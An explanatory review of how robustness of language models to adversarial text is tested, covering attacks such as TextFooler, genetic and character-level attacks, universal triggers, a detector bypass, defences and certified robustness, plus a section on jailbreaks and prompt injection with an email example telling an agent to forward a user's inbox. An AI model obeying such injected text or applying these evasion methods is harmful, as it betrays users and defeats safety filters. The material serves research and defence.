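# How robustness to adversarial text is tested, and why many of the tests mislead

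## What a robustness test of a language model measures

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to process or produce language. People use them to filter spam, sort news, spot abusive comments, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer. A robustness test measures how well a model performs when its input changes in ways that should not change the right answer. The tester takes a text that the model handles correctly, rewords or misspells part of it, and checks whether the model still gets it right. If the right answer is unchanged but the model gets it wrong, the altered text is an adversarial example.

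*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), traces the idea back to 1988, with spam filters as a target by 2004. It became a large research field after 2013, when two groups showed how to compute small changes to an input that make a neural network misclassify it. A few years later, Jia and Liang were the first to attack neural networks that work on text, according to *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019). Much of the later research dealt with classifiers, which give each text one of a few labels, and the field's vocabulary comes from that work.

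### The parts of a test

A test needs an original text with a known right answer, an altered version of that text, and a victim model, in which the test tries to cause errors. It also needs a goal, meaning the kind of error that counts, and constraints that the altered text must meet so that the error can be attributed to the model. A score adds up the results over many texts.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, turned these parts into a definition, because the attacks published until then had no common idea of success. Let F be the model, x a text that F classifies correctly, and x′ the altered text. The goal function G(F, x′) is true if the attack has got what it was after. Each constraint C₁ to Cₙ is also either true or false, and compares the altered text with the original. Then x′ is a successful adversarial example only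 if

G(F, x′) is true, and Cᵢ(x, x′) is true for every i from 1 to n.

G depends on the model's output, while the constraints depend only on the two texts. For a classifier, G is usually met by any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or by one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). Other tasks need other goals. For example, an attack on a translation system might try to change every word of the translation.

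One of their own examples shows the definition at work. The victim is BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, with extra training on film reviews. The original review reads "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." BERT labels it negative, which is right. The attack, a stricter version of a popular synonym attack called TextFooler, changes "film" to "films", and BERT now labels the review positive. So G is true. Whether this counts as a success depends on the constraints, which Morris and colleagues sort into four kinds:

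- Semantics: the text must keep its meaning. The advice is still to skip the cinema and buy the record.
- Grammaticality: the change must not introduce errors, and "skip the films" is correct English.
- Overlap: the two texts must share most of their characters. They differ by one letter.
- Non-suspicion: a reader should not suspect that anyone has tampered with the text.

The example passes, or nearly passes, on all four, but many others do not. TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT switched from positive to negative. G is true there too, but the altered review no longer praises the film. "Great character interaction" became "Gargantuan character interaction", which may keep the sense but doesn't look much like something a reviewer would write.

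Not every test needs all four constraints. Someone trying to get a plagiarised essay past a checker needs correct grammar, but a person sharing an illegal copy of a book can alter it openly, since the readers know about the changes and don't mind them. Even the rule about meaning has exceptions. If the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the right answer.

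The definition specifies what counts as a success and lets the attacker use any method to find one. *TextAttack* (2020), a software framework for building attacks, combines the goal function and the constraints with a transformation, which proposes changes such as synonyms or typos, and a search method, which tries those changes on the model and picks the promising ones.

### Why text is harder to test than images

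In image research, from which the field took its methods, a single number replaces all these constraints. A digital picture is a grid of numbers, and an attacker can change each one by up to a fixed cap. If η is the change and ε is the cap, the condition ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε means that no pixel changes by more than ε. When ε is small enough, nobody sees a difference, so a picture of a cat still shows a cat, and any new answer from the model is an error.

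Text has no such number. Zhang and colleagues give three reasons:

- Text is discrete. No word lies one per cent of the way from "good" to "fine", so an attacker cannot make a change arbitrarily small.
- People notice changes to letters and words, and a spelling or grammar checker may undo them before the text reaches the model.
- A small edit can overturn the meaning. Deleting "not" reverses the sentiment of a sentence, whereas altering a few pixels does not turn a cat into another animal.

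Attack designers therefore settle for substitutes for invisibility, which *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) sorts into two groups. Some attacks are designed to keep the text looking nearly the same, for example by swapping one character for a similar one. Others are designed to preserve its meaning, usually by replacing words with synonyms.

Researchers disagree about how much the visibility of a change matters. In *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) argue that a film review with the visible typos "chancs" and "takke" is an acceptable test, because real people make such typos and a model should handle them. They require the altered text to be valid, meaning that it keeps both the original label and the meaning of the passage that determines the label. A typo in "chances" meets this requirement, and so would a good deal of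 rewording outside that passage.

This seems the right standard for testing a model, but researchers still overlook it. Shaw, Ansari and Ekin (2025), in *Adversarial natural language processing*, describe word-level attacks as ones that mislead a model without changing the overall meaning, but their example changes "The product is excellent" to "The product is terrible". A sentiment classifier would be right to change its label in this case.

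### Two scores

Most results are one of two percentages. Suppose a model correctly classifies 940 of the 1,000 texts in a test set, so its accuracy without an attack is 94%. The attacker skips the 60 texts the model already gets wrong and attacks the other 940, causing the model to mislabel 564 of them.

The attack success rate is the share of attacked texts on which the attack reaches its goal: 564 out of 940, or 60%. Accuracy under attack is the share of all the texts that the model still gets right afterwards. That leaves 376 out of 1,000, or 37.6%. Each follows from the other once the ordinary accuracy is known:

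accuracy under attack = ordinary accuracy × (1 − attack success rate) = 0.94 × 0.40 = 0.376.

The two measures can rank models differently. Suppose a second model gets only 800 of the texts right, and the same attack flips 440 of those. This model is more robust than the first by attack success rate, which is 55%, but less robust by accuracy under attack, which is 36%. Somebody choosing a model to use will usually care more about accuracy under attack, because it counts every text the model gets wrong. Either measure works for comparing two attacks on one model.

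Definitions of the attack success rate also vary. *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) defines it as wrong predictions divided by the total number of adversarial examples. If a tester applied this definition to altered versions of all 1,000 texts, the 60 original mistakes would count as successes as long as they stayed wrong, and the same attack on the first model would score 62.4%. The gap between the definitions is small here, but it grows as the model's ordinary accuracy falls.

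### What the attacker can see

A score also depends on how much the attacker knows about the model. Zang, Hou and colleagues (2020) distinguish four levels of access in *Learning to Attack*. They call the lowest level "blind", which Chen and colleagues call rule-based.

| Level | What the attacker gets from the model | What an attack on the film review might do |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Nothing | Misspell words at random, or add an irrelevant sentence |
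| Decision-based | The final answer, here "negative" | Try a change, see whether the label flips, try another |
| Score-based | The model's confidence in each label | Mask each word in turn to find the ones that matter most, and change those |
| Gradient-based | The model's inner workings | Calculate how strongly each word affects the output, and change the words with the most effect |

Gradients measure how the output would change if the input changed slightly, and computing them requires the model's parameters. Security researchers call this white-box access and the other three levels black-box. Decision-based and score-based attacks get their information by sending inputs to the victim model, and each input counts as one query. A rule-based attack can work without queries, but Zang and colleagues note that random misspellings are easy to defend against, that paraphrases and added sentences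 may change the right answer, and that most attacks of this kind have low success rates.

Researchers disagree about how much access to the model a test should give the attacker, mostly because they have different testers and purposes in mind. Zang and colleagues see little use in gradient-based attacks, because an outsider rarely knows the model's architecture, let alone its parameters. Vassilev and colleagues say the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst possible adversary. Chen and colleagues add that people who evaluate a model before using it usually have full access to it anyway.

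### Comparing algorithms or examining a model

Chen and colleagues base their whole criticism on that question of purpose. For years one group would publish an attack, another a defence against attacks of that kind, and a third a stronger attack. Chen and colleagues call this an algorithm-centric arms race because its results compare algorithms, showing that one attack beats another or that a new defence stops more attacks than its predecessor. The victim model is used only to make these comparisons. A model-centric evaluation studies the model itself, to tell the people who will rely on it where it fails and how badly.

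Suppose a new synonym attack flips 60% of a model's correct answers, where the best earlier attack flipped 50%. The attack's inventors can publish that result, but a company that wants to use the model to catch hate speech learns much less from it. The company still does not know how typos affect the model's accuracy, whether people trying to evade its filter would use similar methods, or how many of the altered texts that flipped the model's answers kept their original meaning.

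Chen and colleagues make three complaints, which correspond roughly to those gaps:

- Coverage is narrow, because testers rely on a single attack or a fixed set of difficult examples and so measure only a few of the model's abilities.
- The protocol is impractical, because testers inherit the settings and metrics of the arms race without asking whether these fit any real use of the model.
- Many samples are invalid, because testers filter them with one fixed threshold, such as a minimum sentence similarity, that cannot suit every kind of alteration.

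"From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation" reuses the attacks that the arms race produced in its own toolkit, RobTest, to evaluate models. One dataset and one agreed set of constraints may be enough for comparing algorithms, but it is a mistake to treat the winning score as a measure of the model's robustness.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Most of the models attacked in these studies were classifiers with a few labels. The best-known language models are now general assistants, which answer almost any request, and agents, which read web pages and email and act on a user's behalf. The same questions about coverage, realism and validity apply to two newer kinds of attack.

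A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce something it should refuse. *SoK* (2026), a survey of such attacks, gives a definition close to the one for classifiers. The attacker starts with a harmful request P that the model M would normally refuse and applies a transformation T to it, and the model responds to the new prompt with R = M(T(P)). The jailbreak succeeds if Judge(R, P) is true, that is, if the response fulfills the original request. The judge, often another language model, takes the place of the goal function. Refusal takes the place of the correct label, and it remains correct however the attacker transforms the request.

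The constraints have largely gone, so the altered prompt T(P) need not resemble the original P. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) lists rewriting, role-play and multi-step reasoning among the current ways of hiding a request's intent. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack that draws a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters. The chatbot refuses the request in plain English but answers the version with the drawing, although both mean the same thing. Because the prompt can change so much, the judge in the survey's definition compares the response with the original request and isn't shown the altered one. Much of the worry about validity is therefore now about the output rather than the input, since a long, compliant answer may still be useless to the person who asked.

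A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that the model reads on someone else's behalf. For example, a user asks an agent to summarise the day's email, and one message contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The attack harms the user, who has done nothing wrong. The NIST glossary uses the term more broadly, for any attack that exploits the mixing of untrusted input with instructions from a more trusted party. It distinguishes direct prompt injection, in which users themselves override the application's instructions, from indirect prompt injection, in which the instruction is hidden in material the model reads.

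*From Models to Services* (2026) notes that attacks on agents can cause wrong actions as well as wrong text. The review cites InjecAgent, a benchmark on which attacks using injected text succeeded 24% of the time against an agent built on GPT-4, now an old model. This is also an attack success rate, but here an attack succeeds when the agent takes an action the attacker wants, such as sending them private data. The attacker can word the injected text freely, as long as it is placed where the agent will read it.

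## How text attacks work and why their success rates are hard to compare

An attack on a text classifier searches the possible rewordings of a text for one that the model gets wrong. If a film review has 20 words and each word has 8 synonyms, there are 9²⁰ − 1 altered versions, or about 12 quintillion, so attack designers use shortcuts to avoid trying them all. The best-known example is TextFooler, a synonym attack introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin et al., 2019).

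### TextFooler on one sentence

TextFooler altered a review that originally read "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The victim model, an LSTM, is an older kind of neural network that processes text one word at a time. It correctly labels the original review negative. TextFooler is a score-based attack, which means it uses the model's confidence in each label. The replacements below are real, but the confidence figures are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

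The attack begins by ranking the words. It deletes each word in turn, sends the shortened review to the model and records how far the confidence in "negative" falls. If F(X) is the model's confidence in the correct label for the full text X, and X∖w is the text without the word w, then the importance of w is

I(w) = F(X) − F(X∖w).

Suppose the model is 95% confident about the full review, 70% confident without "contrived", and 94% confident without "characters". The importance of "contrived" is then 0.25, and the importance of "characters" is 0.01. If deleting a word flips the label, the attack also adds the rise in the new label's score to that word's importance, which moves it further up the ranking. The attack leaves out function words such as "the" because replacing them would break the grammar.

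Next, TextFooler finds up to 50 candidate replacements for the most important word. It uses word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers (a vector). It measures how close two words are by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Ordinary embeddings often put "good" close to "bad" because people use both in similar sentences, so TextFooler uses embeddings adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart.

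Two filters then narrow the candidates. The first keeps only words with the same part of speech as the original. The second puts each remaining candidate into the sentence, uses a separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, to estimate whether the sentence still means roughly the same, and discards candidates that score below a threshold. The second filter has two weaknesses. In the published pseudocode, it compares each new version with the previous version rather than the original, so the meaning can drift further with every replacement. In *TextAttack*'s implementation, it also skips texts shorter than 15 words, which would include this review.

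Finally, the attack tries the surviving candidates on the model. If any of them flips the label, it keeps the one the encoder rates closest in meaning and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the model's confidence most and moves to the next word in the ranking. Here, swapping in "engineered" might lower the confidence to 80%, replacing "situations" with "circumstances" might lower it to 62%, and replacing "totally" with "fully" might lower it to 45%. The last swap changes the label to positive, although the review still says the characters are "fully estranged from reality".

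Computer scientists call this kind of search greedy because it takes the best option at each step and never goes back. The attack fails if it runs out of words to try before the label changes.

The results made TextFooler a standard benchmark. On short film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%, with 16.7% of the words replaced and 166 queries per review on average. On longer IMDB film reviews, it fell from 90.9% to 13.6%, with 6.1% of the words replaced. An older network's accuracy on the IMDB reviews fell from 89.2% to zero. These were strong models for 2019, and the figures don't directly measure how robust current models are.

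### Other ways to alter a text

Ranking words by importance and then changing the important ones is a method older than TextFooler. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, used it to choose which words to misspell. Earlier attacks had mostly relied on gradients, but theirs, DeepWordBug, needs only the model's scores. One of its ranking methods takes the model's score for the text up to and including a word and subtracts the score for the same text without that word. It does the same for the text from that word to the end, then adds the two differences.

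DeepWordBug then swaps, replaces, deletes or inserts a character, for example turning "heart" into "herat". Many classifiers of the time looked up each word in a fixed dictionary and treated any missing word as "unknown", so a typo that a human reader easily corrects removed the word from the model's input. Accuracy fell by an average of 68% for an LSTM that took whole words as input, and by 48% for a network that took individual characters and so had no unknown words.

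Misspellings are easy to see, though, and Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, wanted altered texts that still read like normal prose. They replaced words with near-synonyms and used a language model to discard any that did not fit the surrounding words. Their search is a genetic algorithm, loosely modelled on natural selection:

- It makes 60 slightly different versions of the text, each with one word replaced.
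- It scores each version by the model's confidence in the wrong label.
- It picks pairs of versions as parents, favouring high scorers, and builds each child by taking every word from one parent or the other at random.
- It replaces one more word in each child and repeats the process, for up to 20 rounds.

Because children combine changes from two parents, the attack can find replacements that work well together and, unlike a greedy search, can revise its first choices. It fooled a sentiment model on 97% of the reviews attacked, compared with 52% for a simpler version that made the same kind of replacements greedily. On textual entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the genetic attack succeeded 70% of the time. A year later, TextFooler combined synonyms, as in the genetic attack, with a ranking like DeepWordBug's, and added a check on the meaning of the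 whole sentence.

Both synonym attacks pick candidates without regard to context. For "poor" in "The restaurant service was poor", a list of synonyms may well include "broke", an example from Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020). Their attack, BAE, was one of two that appeared at about the same time and took candidates from a masked language model. Such a model has learned to fill in blanks in a text, so its suggestions fit the sentence. For "This film offers many delights and surprises", TextFooler produced "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises", while BAE produced "This movie offers enough delights and surprises".

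A replacement word can fit the sentence but reverse its meaning. To fill the gap in "the food was ___", the model may well suggest "bad" where the original had "good". BAE relies on a sentence-similarity filter to catch such cases. The other attack, *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020), leaves the original word in place when generating alternatives, so that the word can influence the model's suggestions. For sentiment tasks, it also removes known antonyms. It collects the candidates for every position in a single pass, which helps reduce its running time to 16 seconds per IMDB review, compared with 42 for TextFooler.

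BAE can insert words as well as replace them. When BAE only replaced words, BERT's accuracy on the short film reviews fell to 44.1%, so the attack was weaker than TextFooler, which reduced it to 30.7% in the same experiment. When BAE replaced words and inserted others next to them, accuracy fell to 19.2%.

A different approach rewrites the whole sentence. In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) trained a program on more than 50 million pairs of English sentences. Each pair matched a sentence with a translation of its Czech version back into English. The program takes a sentence and a target grammatical structure, and produces a paraphrase with that structure. For example, "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" became "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". Synonym attacks cannot change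 word order in this way.

The paraphraser gets no feedback from the victim model. It produces ten rewordings of each review, and a review counts as broken if the model got the original right and at least one rewording wrong. The paraphraser broke 41.8% of film reviews, compared with 20.2% for ordinary back-translation. In a sample of the successful paraphrases, crowdworkers gave 77.1% the same label as the original. The 41.8% can't be compared directly with the genetic attack's 97%, because the genetic attack could query the model thousands of times for a single review.

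### Four interchangeable parts

*TextAttack* makes such differences easier to see by splitting every attack into the same four parts: goal function, constraints, transformation and search method. The framework rebuilds 16 published attacks in this way. Five of them look like this, all with the same goal of causing any wrong label:

| Attack | Transformation | Main constraints | Search method |
|---|---|---|---|
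| DeepWordBug | Misspell a word | At most 30 character edits | Greedy, most important word first |
| Genetic attack | Swap in one of the 8 nearest words | At most 20% of words changed; word similarity; fit with neighbouring words | Genetic algorithm |
| TextFooler | Swap in one of the 50 nearest words | Word similarity; part of speech; sentence similarity | Greedy, most important word first |
| BERT-Attack | Swap in one of BERT's 48 top suggestions | At most 40% of words changed; sentence similarity of at least 0.2 | Greedy, most important word first |
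| BAE (replacement only) | Swap in one of BERT's 50 top suggestions | Part of speech; sentence similarity of at least 0.936 | Greedy, most important word first |

Four of the five attacks use the same basic search, so the attacks differ mostly in which substitutes they accept. BERT-Attack and BAE are similar, but BERT-Attack requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.2, while BAE requires at least 0.936.

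Success rates are hard to compare because an attack may score higher by searching better or by accepting worse substitutes, and the success rate alone doesn't distinguish the two. For example, an attack that could replace any adjective with any other could turn "a riveting film" into "a boring film", and even a poor search would then flip nearly every label.

TextFooler's lead over the genetic attack may not mean that its simple greedy search is better than the genetic attack's much more elaborate one, because the two attacks also had different constraints. Jin and colleagues reported a success rate of 99.7% for TextFooler against 97.0% for the genetic attack on IMDB reviews, and 95.8% against 70.0% on textual entailment. But TextFooler considered 50 candidate replacements per word, while the genetic attack considered 8 and kept the 4 that fitted best. The genetic attack also failed if it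 had to change more than 20% of the words in a text (25% for entailment), and TextFooler had no such limit.

The two attacks also disagreed about how close a synonym had to be, which is easy to miss because both settings in TextAttack contain the number 0.5. For TextFooler, 0.5 is the lowest cosine allowed between the old word and the new one. For the genetic attack, it is the largest squared distance allowed. For vectors u and v of length 1, separated by an angle θ,

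‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ,

so a squared distance of at most 0.5 means a cosine of at least 0.75. The genetic attack was therefore much the stricter of the two. To add to the confusion, Jin and colleagues give TextFooler's threshold as 0.7 in their paper, while Morris and colleagues and TextAttack both put it at 0.5.

The attacked models seem to have differed too. The comparison's figures for the genetic attack are identical to those Alzantot and colleagues had published for their own models. That team had cut the IMDB reviews to 100 words, and its entailment model differed from the one TextFooler attacked.

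### Comparing searches under equal constraints

To separate the two explanations, Morris and colleagues ran both search methods with the same constraints. They attacked BERT on 1,000 short film reviews, first with TextFooler's own constraints and then with a much stricter set that they had adjusted to match human judgements of meaning.

| Constraints | Search method | Attack success rate | Average queries |
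|---|---|---|---|
| Loose (TextFooler's) | Greedy | 91.1% | 77 |
| Loose (TextFooler's) | Genetic | 95.0% | 3,226 |
| Strict | Greedy | 10.6% | 27 |
| Strict | Genetic | 12.0% | 4,432 |

The genetic search had the higher success rate under both the loose and the strict constraints, so TextFooler's reported lead had come from its looser constraints. The genetic search also needed more than 40 times as many queries under the loose constraints and more than 160 times as many under the strict ones. Changing the constraints moved the success rate by at least 80 percentage points, compared with at most 4 for changing the search method.

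One model and one dataset are a narrow basis for a general conclusion, but a larger study by much the same group had similar results. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared ten search variants on BERT and an LSTM, using three datasets and three sources of substitutes, each with its own fixed constraints. The genetic search had a higher success rate than TextFooler's search in 14 of the 15 combinations tested.

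The source of substitute words again made a large difference. Against BERT on the short film reviews, the same greedy search succeeded 20.6% of the time with neighbours from word embeddings, 59.4% with WordNet, a database of synonyms, and 78.6% with HowNet, which groups words by shared units of meaning. A researcher who introduced a new search and also switched from embeddings to HowNet could report a large improvement that had little to do with the search.

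The search method also matters. Across all the searches, success rates on those reviews ranged only from 17.0% to 21.8% with the embeddings, which allowed few substitutes, but from 48.8% to 82.4% with HowNet. A good search evidently helps most when the constraints allow many substitutes.

The genetic algorithm also compares poorly with beam search, a simpler method that keeps the eight most promising versions of a text at each step and extends all of them. It had a higher success rate than beam search in only one of the 15 combinations, and it used more queries in 11. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for short texts. For long texts they prefer TextFooler's search, because the number of queries it needs grows in proportion to the text's length, while the number beam search needs grows with the square of the length.

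Their results also suggest that TextFooler's ranking of words seems mainly to keep the number of changes down, at least when substitutes are scarce. Jin and colleagues had tested the ranking by picking words at random instead, and BERT's accuracy under attack on the film reviews rose from 11.5% to 68.3%. But they had held the share of changed words fixed, so an attack that started with unimportant words could not compensate by changing more. Yoo and colleagues let the random version continue through the whole text. With the embeddings, it then succeeded on 17.6% of the reviews, compared with 17.0% for the ranked version.

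The same doubt applies to other claimed improvements. Li and colleagues reported that BERT-Attack cut BERT's accuracy on IMDB reviews to 11.4%, compared with 13.6% for TextFooler. But when Jin and colleagues switched off TextFooler's sentence-similarity check, its figure dropped to 11.2%, so relaxing a constraint can by itself produce a gain of that size. BERT-Attack did use about half as many queries as the unchecked TextFooler, and its altered texts scored higher for similarity, at 0.86 against 0.82. Yoo and colleagues criticise a more extreme case, a 2019 sampling attack by Huangzhao Zhang and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues reported beating the genetic attack, but they had set no constraints to preserve meaning, and Yoo and colleagues could not replicate the results.

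Reported success rates vary even for the same attack. The genetic attack originally had a 97% success rate against an LSTM on IMDB reviews, but TextAttack's version, which tests more strictly whether a word fits its context, reached only 73%. TextFooler's success rate against BERT on the short film reviews is 87% when calculated from Jin and colleagues' figures, 89% with TextAttack's version, and 91% in Morris and colleagues' results. It is only 64% when calculated from the accuracies that Garg and Ramakrishnan report for the same dataset and type of model. Their sentence-similarity threshold of 0.8 may explain part of the gap.

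## How defences work and how attacks and defences answered each other

A defence against adversarial text changes either the model or the text that reaches it. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) sorts the published defences into three families. Some train the model on altered inputs, some find the alterations and undo them, and some prove that certain alterations cannot change the model's answer. The survey describes the whole field as a response to attacks. That is true in general, but people less often build a defence to stop one particular attack, or an attack to beat one particular defence.

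### Training on altered texts

The most direct defence is to train the model on attacked examples. The defender runs an attack such as TextFooler on the training reviews, gives each altered review the label of its original, and trains the model on the original and altered reviews. If changing "totally estranged from reality" to "fully estranged from reality" made the model classify a negative review as positive, the training data now includes the altered review with the label "negative".

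Adversarial training works best against the attack that supplied the examples. It covers only a tiny part of the possible alterations, and the protection may not carry over to other kinds of change. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained BERT against one-character changes in short film reviews. The success rate of a one-character attack fell from 64% to 20%, but TextFooler's stayed at 95%. Training against a word-level attack lowered TextFooler's success rate to 71%, but the one-character attack still succeeded 67% of the time, and accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 92% to 81%.

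Newer models show the same gap. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tested rerankers, which order search results by relevance. Inserting an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage raised its score 21.1% of the time. Training on misspelled and shuffled words did not help (23.0%), while training on inserted sentences cut the rate to 0.2%. But training on inserted sentences did not help against misspellings and shuffling, which still succeeded 96% of the time. Combining methods cut the success rate to 0.3% for insertions and 81% for misspellings. These attacks could run for 512 rounds with up to 256 candidates in each, and Tamber and colleagues found that smaller budgets made the models look stronger than they were.

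Generating altered texts is slow, so another form of adversarial training skips the words and alters their embeddings. If X stands for the embeddings of a text, y for its correct label and L for the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is, the aim is to find the model parameters θ that achieve

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(X + δ), y) ].

The inner part searches for the shift δ, no larger than ε, that increases the model's loss the most. It takes several steps of length α in the direction that increases the loss, and pulls δ back whenever it exceeds ε. The outer part then adjusts the model to reduce the loss under that shift. The cap ε comes from image research, where it kept changes invisible, and here it limits changes to embeddings.

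FreeLB, a method from 2020, usually sets ε, its cap on the size of the shift, very low, for example at 0.01. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) removed the cap in *Searching for an Effective Defender* and called the result FreeLB++. One of them had led the work on BERT-Attack. Without the cap, t steps of length α can still move the shift by at most tα, so the number of steps limits how far the search reaches. On AG News, a collection of news stories in four categories, raising FreeLB's cap from 0.01 to 1 increased accuracy under TextFooler from 30.5% to 45.8%, and removing the cap gave the same result as setting it to 1. Beyond about 30 steps, accuracy fell again, perhaps because the shifted texts no longer resembled the originals.

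This method doesn't require a list of synonyms or a particular attack. But a shifted embedding usually doesn't correspond to an actual word, so training may include inputs that no attacker could type and leave out some possible attacks.

### Correcting the spelling, and an attack that got round it

A simpler defence against misspellings is to correct them before the text reaches the classifier. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) describes a program for this, motivated by spammers who misspell words to get past filters. The program represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered collection of the letters between, so "beautiful" and "beuatiful" have the same representation. A neural network then uses the surrounding words to predict the intended word. For words outside that network's vocabulary, the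 program can use a second network with a larger vocabulary or substitute a neutral word such as "a".

One well-chosen character edit reduced BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 90.3% to 45.8%, and the word recogniser raised it back to 75%. When the edit could only swap two neighbouring letters, accuracy fell to 64.1%. Adversarial training then raised it only to 69.2%, while the recogniser raised it to 88.3%.

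The recogniser that corrected the most words was not always the best defence. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by sensitivity, which is the number of different outputs an attacker can induce divided by the number of misspelled versions tried. If 100 misspellings of a sentence produce only 5 different corrected sentences, the sensitivity is 0.05 and the attacker has 5 chances to fool the classifier. A recogniser that makes fewer mistakes but spreads them over 40 different sentences may be easier to exploit.

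*Robust Encodings* (2020) groups words that typos could confuse with one another and gives the classifier only the group. For most sentences, typos can then produce so few distinct classifier inputs that the tester can try them all and compute the accuracy under attack exactly, without depending on the quality of an attack's search. Sentences with more than 10,000 possible inputs count as failures.

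Both defences came with rules for attackers, who could change only the inner letters of a word, had to leave words of fewer than four letters alone, could not change the same word twice, and could use only lowercase letters. The reason for these rules was that people can still read words whose inner letters are jumbled. Abad Rocamora and colleagues built an attack called Charmer and ran it against both defences with and without the rules. Charmer tests each position in the text by putting a space there, tries every character at the 20 positions where the space did the most damage, keeps the most damaging edit and starts again.

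Under all the rules, Charmer succeeded against robust encodings only 0.96% of the time. When its designers lifted only the restriction to lowercase letters, Charmer could insert spaces and punctuation, and it succeeded 98.09% of the time. The same change raised its success rate against Pruthi and colleagues' recogniser from 70.3% to 99.2%. With no rules, the rate was 100% against both. Robust encodings protected the classifier against the edits they were designed for, which did not include added spaces.

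A more flexible version of the same idea rewrites the whole text. In *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023) ran TextFooler on a training set and saved every intermediate version of each text. They then trained a text generator, T5, to turn each version back into the original and to leave unaltered texts unchanged. The classifier is unchanged, so the rewriter can protect a model that its owner cannot retrain.

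The rewriter cut TextFooler's success rate against BERT from 95.2% to 76.0% on short film reviews and from 81.8% to 27.0% on AG News. It also helped against DeepWordBug's misspellings, which it had never seen, but BAE's success rate on the film reviews barely changed (66.1% before, 65.8% after). Gupta and colleagues suspect this is because BAE takes its substitutes from a language model. They also point out that an attacker could target the rewriter itself, though without seeing its scores.

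### Detecting altered texts

Rewriting every text risks damaging unaltered ones. ADFAR, a 2021 defence that Gupta and colleagues used for comparison, randomly replaces words only in texts that a trained detector flags as altered. Like the rewriter, it relies on examples from a known attack. In their tests, it reduced TextFooler's success rate on all four datasets, but against BAE the defended model did worse than plain BERT on three of the four. Substitutes that fit their sentences may be harder to detect, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

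Detection also produced the clearest example in this literature of attacks and defences answering each other. In 2019 Wallace and colleagues published universal triggers, short phrases that flip a classifier's label for almost any text they are attached to. For example, putting "zoning zoombie" in front of "this movie is awesome" changes the label to negative. The attacker uses gradients to search for the phrase once and can then add it to thousands of texts. Against a convolutional network, a fairly small type of classifier, two-word triggers cut accuracy on film reviews to below 2%.

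Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, responded to trigger attacks with a trap. The defender chooses some words, such as "queen gambit", adds them to negative reviews, labels those reviews positive and includes the altered reviews in the training data. This plants a weakness in the model, so a search for triggers tends to end at or near the planted words. A second network learns to recognise the pattern these words produce in the model's last layer and flags texts that show it. In most cases DARCY detected up to 99% of the triggers and wrongly flagged less than 2% of ordinary texts.

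Le and colleagues expected attackers to adapt. They tested six kinds of attacker, some of whom knew about the traps and changed their search to avoid them, and they recommended planting several traps for each label. One attacker could also use the detector but ran the original trigger search unchanged.

Peng, He and colleagues (2024), in *Bypassing DARCY Defense*, combined the two advantages. Their attack runs candidate triggers through the detector, keeps those that produce output close to that for ordinary texts, and picks the most damaging of them. On film reviews with a convolutional network, DARCY caught 99.5% of the original triggers but only 1.7% of the new ones. The new triggers reduced the model's accuracy from 75.5% to 0.7%. With a recurrent network, detection fell from 100% to 36.1%. An outsider could rarely run the detector this freely, so these results show more about the limits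 of the defence than about the danger in everyday use. Researchers call an attack redesigned for a particular defence an adaptive attack.

### Certified robustness

A certified defence is meant to end the cycle of new attacks and new defences with a proof that no substitution from a fixed list can change the model's answer. The tester calculates a bound on what any attack using those substitutions could achieve, instead of running an attack.

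*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) uses interval bound propagation. For each word, the method finds the lowest and highest value of each number in the embeddings of the word's permitted substitutes. It then calculates the lowest and highest value that each later part of the network can produce. Suppose a tiny network computes 2a − b and outputs "positive" whenever the result is above zero. If the permitted substitutes keep a between 0.2 and 0.5 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, the result is at least 2 × 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.1. This proves that the output is "positive" for every combination of substitutes, without testing each one.

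The intervals also include combinations of values that no real word has, so the bounds are looser than necessary. Training the network to keep its bounds tight helps, but they still get looser with every layer, and *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that for BERT they become too loose to use.

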